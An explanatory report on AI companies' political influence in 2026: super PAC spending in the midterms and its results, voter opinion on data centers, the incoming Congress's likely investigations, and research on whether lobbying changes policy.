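Meta also funds super PACs that support the AI industry, according to Urwin (2025) in *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI’s Future*. Meta set them up mainly for state elections, which fall outside the FEC totals for House and Senate races.

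### How much reached the races

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. A second tracker, from the publication Transformer, counted $72.3 million as of November 6. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups aligned with the industry and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The super PACs' post-election reports were due on December 3, so both totals may change.

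The Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors are drowning out ordinary voters. The side asking for more regulation outspent the side asking for less, which complicates that argument. But much of the money for stricter rules also came from people in the AI industry, so the spending gap does not show that ordinary voters had an equal voice.

Over roughly the same period, January 2025 to September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported spending at least $15 million on federal lobbying, while AI super PACs spent about five times as much on candidates. Anthropic gave Public First Action more than four times what it spent on lobbying. The gap closes when the largest companies are included, because Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $78 million on lobbying in 2025 alone, though that lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

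Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace. It reported spending more than $24 million on primaries through June, spent about $10 million on the general election, and finished with just over $20 million left. Those amounts don't account for about $70 million of the $125 million it said it had raised. Some of that may have gone to policy advertising, staff and state races, and the $125 million may include pledges.

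The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings. When a super PAC pays a company that then hires others, the PAC's FEC report may show only the first payment. A watchdog group alleges that the practice breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

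Most of the money went into primaries. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, Sledge found, and by late October contested general election races had received only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may explain why the super PACs put so little into the general election, but primaries also suit this kind of spending because fewer people vote in them and, in a safe district, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

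### New York: the better-funded side lost

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' total lower, at $21.3 million, which is still more than two fifths of everything they spent on primaries.

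Bores, the candidate who drew the most AI money, came second to Micah Lasher, even though Public First's side had spent nearly twice as much on the race as Leading the Future. The result was not a clear policy victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future mainly objected to the stricter version of the RAISE Act that Bores had wanted. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it, and the network then supported the law while still opposing Bores. Defeating him could warn other lawmakers that a strict AI bill might bring millions of dollars in attack ads. Bores told Sledge that the spending also "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

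### South Carolina and Colorado

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, than on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Estimates of the AI money behind Graham range from $3.2 million (Transformer's tracker) to $4.8 million (Stan). *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put the total at $4.5 million shortly before the vote, over three times what AI booster groups had spent on any other candidate.

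The nickname may have hurt Graham, but Republicans also lost Senate seats in races that drew little AI money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Roger Marshall lost in Kansas, where Alliance for a Better Future spent only $81,000 to support him. The swing toward Democrats is a simpler explanation for both losses.

In Colorado's 8th District, groups that want stricter AI rules were on the winning side. You Can Push Back spent $977,000 to help Manny Rutinel win the Democratic nomination, and Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel then beat Evans, a lead sponsor of the Ratepayer Protection Act on data center costs. Evans had won this swing district by less than a percentage point in 2024, so he was vulnerable even without AI money against him.

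### What the win rates are worth

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, for Transformer, that industry super PACs had done poorly while "safety PACs won big". He thought AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries had won, by CNBC's count. But a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake claimed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

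White's combined figures for crypto and AI are a poor measure of AI spending. In the competitive races decided by November 4, the two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race.

Results for the AI networks alone fit Hashim's view of Leading the Future. He counts South Carolina as its only competitive general election race. Gage adds Montana's 1st District and North Carolina's 1st, where its candidates also lost. The $509,000 it spent in North Carolina went to Laurie Buckhout's primary campaign, which may be why Hashim left that race out. But in Florida's 25th District, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat the network supported, beat a Republican backed by Public First.

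Public First's record depends almost entirely on party:

| Candidates Gage names | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | 1 | 0 |
| Leading the Future, Republicans in competitive races | 0 | 3 |
| Public First, Democrats | 4 | 0 |
| Public First, Republicans | 1 | 4 |

Of these 13 candidates, every Democrat won and every Republican lost except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Public First had supported in his primary. The claim that safety PACs "won big" is therefore true only of the Democrats they backed, and the results don't show how much of the outcome was due to the money rather than the national swing.

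Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record, since all 11 of their general election targets lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the record covers ten politicians. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, a problem Gage acknowledges. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat in Los Angeles, and his defeat is harder to attribute to the swing against Republicans.

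Hashim expects lawmakers to fear industry super PACs less. That could happen even if the money had no effect on the results, because incumbents judge a threat partly by its reputation. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Leading the Future has promised a "multi-cycle effort" and still has money for 2028.

### What voters thought about AI

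Polls found that most people opposed data centers in their own area and that many were worried about AI more generally.

| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, cited by the Campaign Legal Center | Americans | 70% oppose building AI data centers in their local area |
| CNN, September 2026 | Americans | Over 75% have fears and concerns about the growth of AI |
| Exit polls, November 2026 | Midterm voters | 76% oppose a data center in their community; 57% think AI will do more harm than good |
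| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | 56% call AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote |

These questions measure different things. People may oppose a nearby data center but have no opinion on how the government should test frontier models. The CNN result combines people who have mild concerns with those who are afraid.

Hashim's view that AI decided few votes could still be right despite the 56 percent figure, because voters can call many issues major factors. About nine in ten said the same of corruption, according to *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A voter worried about AI, prices and corruption might have chosen the same candidate without the worry about AI.

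Others think AI played a larger role in the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, makes a similar argument about anger over data centers. Both could be right about close races, but the Democrats' majorities were too large for a few close races to explain.

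The evidence from ballot measures is stronger because people voted on data centers directly. The industry lost 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, including almost 20 in Ohio, according to Gage. It won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Communities that put such a measure on the ballot probably had more opposition than most, so the results do not represent the whole country. Even so, the measures can stop construction. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity, Hashim reported.

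### What the new Congress may do

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), another law firm briefing, reports that Democrats had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. Democrats take control on January 3, 2027. The change of majority matters a good deal for data centers. Rouhandeh reports that Newsweek rated members of Congress on the issue from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), with Republicans averaging 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

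With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They are also far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Trump posted only "VETO" on election night.

Hashim expects an AI law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He argues that some Republicans will now defy Trump, and that Trump may become more willing to sign such a bill. Morrison Foerster considers comprehensive legislation unlikely and expects Congress to turn to hearings and requests for information instead. Less would have to change for this second forecast to come true, since a committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature.

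Committee leaders have promised to use that power. Robert Garcia, in line to chair the House Oversight Committee, responded to the election with "Lawyer up." Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, posted "Subpoenas." Committees will probably issue subpoenas early in the year, once they have organized, but incoming chairs can already send letters asking companies to preserve documents.

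WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda. It predicts questions about how developers test models before release, how the Pentagon's relations with them affected its purchasing, and whether industry pressure influenced export licenses for chips. It also expects scrutiny of companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to Trump's White House ballroom. WilmerHale's *After the Election* (2026) says several committees could question a company about the same matter. Both firms sell advice on responding to investigations, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the lawmakers' own statements are consistent with their warnings.

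Nvidia was an early target of congressional scrutiny. Lawmakers were already asking whether the company had complied with export controls when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, after what the board called "input from senior levels of the United States government". *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Three House committees, still under Republican control, had scheduled an interview with Huang for December 1, and their chairs said that his return did not settle the national security questions.

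The lobbying registers will take longer to reflect the election. A firm that began lobbying for an AI company the day after the vote would have until mid-December to register. Fortune reported on election day that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. A former official does not become a lobbyist under the Act just by joining a company.

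## Whether lobbying money changes policy

Critics of the AI industry blame its lobbying for the lack of strict federal rules. The companies and their lobbyists reply that officials need help to understand the technology, and that a single agency can take a product off the market. Research on other industries suggests that lobbying usually changes a policy's chances of adoption only slightly, but that even a slight change can be worth far more to a company than the lobbying costs.

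### The critics' case

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI under President Biden, blames lobbying most explicitly. She told Taffe that lobbying had directly led Washington to give the industry loose guidance from the executive branch instead of enforceable rules. She counted the failed attempt to stop states from regulating AI as a loss for the companies, but thought the second quarter of 2026 had gone well for them because little else had changed in federal legislation.

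Under her argument, lobbying can work even if it wins no votes. A company that wants few rules gets its way when Congress does nothing, and no lawmaker has to defend that inaction in public.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", while the public wants regulation and accountability. "All" is an exaggeration, since super PACs that want stricter AI rules outspent the industry's in the midterms. His claim is closer to the truth for lobbyists. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023, though "industry" presumably includes record labels and others who want AI developers restrained.

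Issue One is more concerned about executives' access to the White House. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg got a seat on the White House's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council within hours of jury verdicts against his company over harm to children. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen also have seats. According to Issue One, the White House later intervened so that Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai would not have to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. The group also says Meta tried to get legal immunity from child safety and privacy claims written into the Kids Online Safety Act.

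Lobbyists have also had such access. On December 10, 2025, the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman and several technology executives met President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the White House. They successfully pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Trump signed his order against state AI laws the next day.

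These examples support Issue One's complaint about access more than its use of lobbying totals to measure influence. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, but Huang had a seat on the council and Anthropic had to take its newest models offline.

The Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' heavy donations to Trump's inauguration brought clear "returns" in influence over policy, and that the companies then turned to Congress. The order of events fits that account, but also a simpler one in which the companies gave money to an administration that already wanted light regulation.

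### The companies' case

Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with the industry super PAC Leading the Future. He called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length (Chalfant, 2026, in *Debatable*). He argued that such rules would be obsolete before they took effect. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had no stake in the industry's campaign but made a similar point. He thought governments were so far behind that they often did not know which questions to ask, and that companies knew things about new capabilities and safety tests that officials did not.

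Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, who argued the other side, agreed that the government should collect as much information from companies as it can, but he wanted AI companies to be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author." The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears. Officials' lack of expertise is a good reason to question companies closely, but it does not justify a company drafting a bill in confidence or spending millions on elections. Chilukuri himself complained that campaign finance and the revolving door between government and industry had destroyed the trust that cooperation needs.

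Lobbyists also point to the number of agencies that can affect an AI company. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Taffe that AI faces export controls, like semiconductors; needs infrastructure, like telecommunications and energy; is sold to the military, like weapons; and raises liability questions, like social media. A company with all these problems may hire more lobbyists even if it only wants to avoid surprises. The June export controls on Anthropic's models make this explanation plausible.

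Some companies also ask for more oversight, so the industry is not a single lobby against regulation. Anthropic has proposed federal rules for frontier models, and Taffe found that AI companies disagree about model safeguards, open models and the federal role. But a company can support oversight in general and still seek a weak version of it, as critics accused Anthropic of doing when its draft bill leaked in October.

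### What research on other industries found

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) illustrates the puzzle with the sugar industry. By one estimate, the industry saved its subsidy in 1985 with $192,000 in campaign contributions, and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years. If contributions offered returns like that, companies would rush to give more. Yet 40 percent of the Fortune 500 did not have a political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's managers give to candidates.

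Three economists reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or was associated with votes against the donors. The economists then ran their own test on House members from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's 0-to-100 scores of how much members voted its way.

When the economists compared each member only with that member's own record over the years, they found no effect of money on the score. In their initial estimates, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs went with a rise of at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30. Even that small rise appeared because donors had mostly been giving to politicians who already agreed with them.

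The result does not apply directly to AI lobbying. It concerns limited donations to candidates before super PACs existed, when interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions. It also concerns recorded votes, but a lobbyist may help a client more by changing a bill's wording months before a vote. The economists suggest that donations may buy a chance to be heard.

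For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly selected 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed each issue for four years. Sixty percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. The better-funded side won about half the time, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine.

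A main reason was that rich and poor groups often ended up on the same side, according to Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*. The sides were also mixed in the AI fights of 2026. Anthropic and Nvidia disagreed about selling chips to China, and unions joined oil companies in supporting faster permits.

A group that loses half the time can still have influence. Baumgartner and colleagues found a strong bias toward keeping policy as it is, and existing policy may already favor the groups that won earlier fights. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) uses this bias to reconcile their study with work by political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups affect which policies the government adopts. A few established groups can get much of what they want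 even if total spending on the two sides cancels out.

Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 98-issue study, add that business does well when nobody opposes it or when its opponents lack the resources to fight everywhere. This is a particular worry for AI because civil society groups fought the 2025 moratorium on state laws, but far fewer are likely to follow how the Commerce Department sets minimum standards for the people who evaluate models.

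### Small effects and large returns

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) comes closest to estimating how much it costs to influence policy. It covers 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, and 559 companies and trade associations that spent about $608 million on lobbying.

Kang tracked individual policies instead of whole bills because a proposal that fails in one bill can pass in another. A tax credit for solar power, for example, failed with an energy bill and then became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Advocates of federal preemption tried a similar approach in 2025, first with the president's tax and spending bill and then with the annual defense bill.

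On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing groups canceled out about a fifth of each other's direct effects. Even without opposition, a group would have to spend $3 million or more to change that chance by 1.2 points.

The average policy was worth more than $500 million to the group concerned, so a 1.2-point change in its chances was worth about $6 million, twice the $3 million cost of lobbying. In Kang's full model, the average return on lobbying is 137 to 152 percent. Lobbying can therefore be a good investment for a company even if it rarely determines what Congress does.

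The estimates depend on assumptions that fit AI less well than energy. Kang inferred how much each group spent on each policy by assuming that it spends until another dollar would bring only a dollar of expected benefit. A new company still building its Washington office may spend much less than that, or more. She also grouped energy companies into four coalitions, such as coal and nuclear, whose members lobby together, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would not fit into one coalition.

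Lobbying may have had a much larger effect on the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. EPIC's *Ashwin Rode*, a University of Chicago research page, describes a study that used prediction-market prices to estimate how the bill would change each company's value, then compared those changes with lobbying spending. The study found average returns above 400 percent and estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. The 12-point figure is 240 times Kang's average, but Kang's average includes hundreds of minor policies, while Waxman-Markey would have affected much of the economy.

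Companies that expected to lose from the climate bill also lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. If the same holds for AI, companies will find it easier to block a strict federal law than to get Congress to pass one that overrides state laws.

### Studies of AI companies' influence

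Research on AI lobbying has mostly described how companies try to influence policy, without measuring whether they succeed. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about regulatory capture, which they defined as industry influence that leads to policies against the public interest. The interviewees were experts from government, universities and civil society, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

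| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of these experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none at all, whereas the best-known theory of capture holds that large companies seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Yet most did not think companies had captured US policy when they were interviewed. The interviews took place before most of the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying, so the experts might answer differently now.

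Birhane, Angius and colleagues reached a much harsher conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation, searched 100 news articles for them, and found 249 instances. The most common involved shaping public debate and evading or stretching existing laws. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

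They call the situation an emergency but acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. News articles are a poor sample for measuring this, because reporters are more likely to write about a company that bends a rule than about one that follows it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for a less visible kind of influence. Its author analyzed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, searching for shared assumptions about technology and the public interest that serve the industry.

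The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. It examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for input about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators.

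The study examined public comments, but a company can save its best arguments for a private meeting. It also didn't measure what agencies did with the comments. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is mixed on that question. Some studies found that businesses have more influence than others over final rules. But an analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

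### Why cause is hard to show

Companies lobby more when the government threatens them, which can make successful lobbying look useless. Suppose that in a quiet year, a bill that would hurt a company has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the company spends $1 million on lobbying. The next year, a scandal raises the chance to 50 percent, and the company spends $5 million and gets it down to 40 percent. Across the two years, lobbying and the bill's chance of passing both rose, even though the second year's lobbying cut that chance by 10 percentage points.

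Lobbying can also get credit for decisions it didn't cause. A friendly government attracts lobbyists because they expect it to listen, so spending and favorable decisions rise together even if the money changes nothing. Policy can shape lobbying, as it did in March 2026, when the White House published a framework for AI policy and left Congress to carry it out. Lobbyists then planned to spend more of their time on Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026).

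Congress passes few bills on any subject, which further weakens Kak's best evidence, that it passed little AI legislation. Only 4.1 percent of the bills and joint resolutions in the Congress that Kang studied became law, and 72 percent of the energy policies in her data never reached the floor of either chamber. Most AI bills would have failed even if no company had hired a lobbyist. Kak could still be right, because lobbying might have stopped the few that had a real chance, but the lack of a law cannot show that it did.

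A better test would compare similar proposals that differ only in how hard companies lobbied on them. Federal lobbying reports are not detailed enough for that.

### Spending as a share of revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI have spent very little on their record lobbying compared with their revenue. Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a preliminary figure (Lipschultz and Metz, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal).

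| | Federal lobbying | Revenue | Lobbying per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April to June 2025 | $920,000 | $787 million | $1.17 |
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | $1.56 million | $4.73 billion | 33 cents |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | over $11.5 billion | 17 cents |
| OpenAI, January to March 2026 | $1.02 million | $5.7 billion | 18 cents |
| OpenAI, April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | $6.7 billion | 18 cents |

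Anthropic's lobbying spending more than doubled in a year, reaching a company record for a single quarter. Its revenue grew much faster, so lobbying's share of revenue fell by about 85 percent, to one of the company's lowest quarterly levels.

Such low shares are not new. According to Ansolabehere and colleagues, defense companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, while the Pentagon spent about $134 billion on procurement contracts. The donations came to about 10 cents per $1,000 of contracts, excluding lobbying.

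Lobbying's small share of revenue can support either side of the argument. Critics can point out that influence is cheap. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $126 million a day in the second quarter, so its lobbying that quarter would have paid for itself by cutting the risk of losing one day's revenue by 1.6 percentage points. This comparison overstates the benefit, because a lost day would also save some costs and the June controls affected only two models. Skeptics can draw on Tullock's question to argue that if a few million dollars more would reliably buy better policy, companies with this much revenue would presumably already be spending it.

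### What companies sought and got in 2026

The results of the year's main fights were mixed, and each has at least one good explanation besides lobbying.

| What companies sought | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster federal permits for data centers and power lines | **Gain.** A permitting bill became law in December | Unions, manufacturers, and both fossil fuel and renewable energy companies wanted it too |
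| No national pause on data center construction | **Gain.** Congress did not pass one | Trump supported construction, and by late July neither party's leaders had endorsed a pause |
| An end to export controls on Anthropic's two newest models | **Gain.** Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days | Anthropic added a safeguard and promised more cooperation on testing |
| Electricity cost rules that treat data centers like other large users | **Loss.** The permitting law singles out computing | Data centers caused much of the growth in demand, and voters were angry about them |
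| A federal law overriding state AI laws | **Loss so far.** Congress had not passed one by the midterms | Most bills fail, and some advocacy groups wanted states to keep their powers |
| Military contracts that keep Anthropic's two limits on the use of Claude | **Mostly a loss.** One court ruled for Anthropic, but another upheld its exclusion | The Pentagon wanted control over all lawful uses, and judges decided the cases on legal grounds |

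The permitting law is the industry's clearest success in Congress, but it is also the one AI companies deserve the least credit for. The end of the export controls is easier to trace to a company's own efforts, though Anthropic's engineers may have contributed more to it than its registered lobbyists did.

The table leaves out some of the cases where lobbying is most likely to work, such as when a committee softens a clause before publishing a bill or a lawmaker drops a proposal after a phone call. Agenda-setting, the channel that came up most often in the interviews by Wei and colleagues, would also mostly happen before there was a bill.

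Six well-known outcomes also would not reveal an effect as small as the one Kang measured. Anthropic spent at least $5.5 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. If each dollar had the effect Kang estimated for energy lobbying, spending it all on a single policy would have changed that policy's chances by about 2 percentage points at most.
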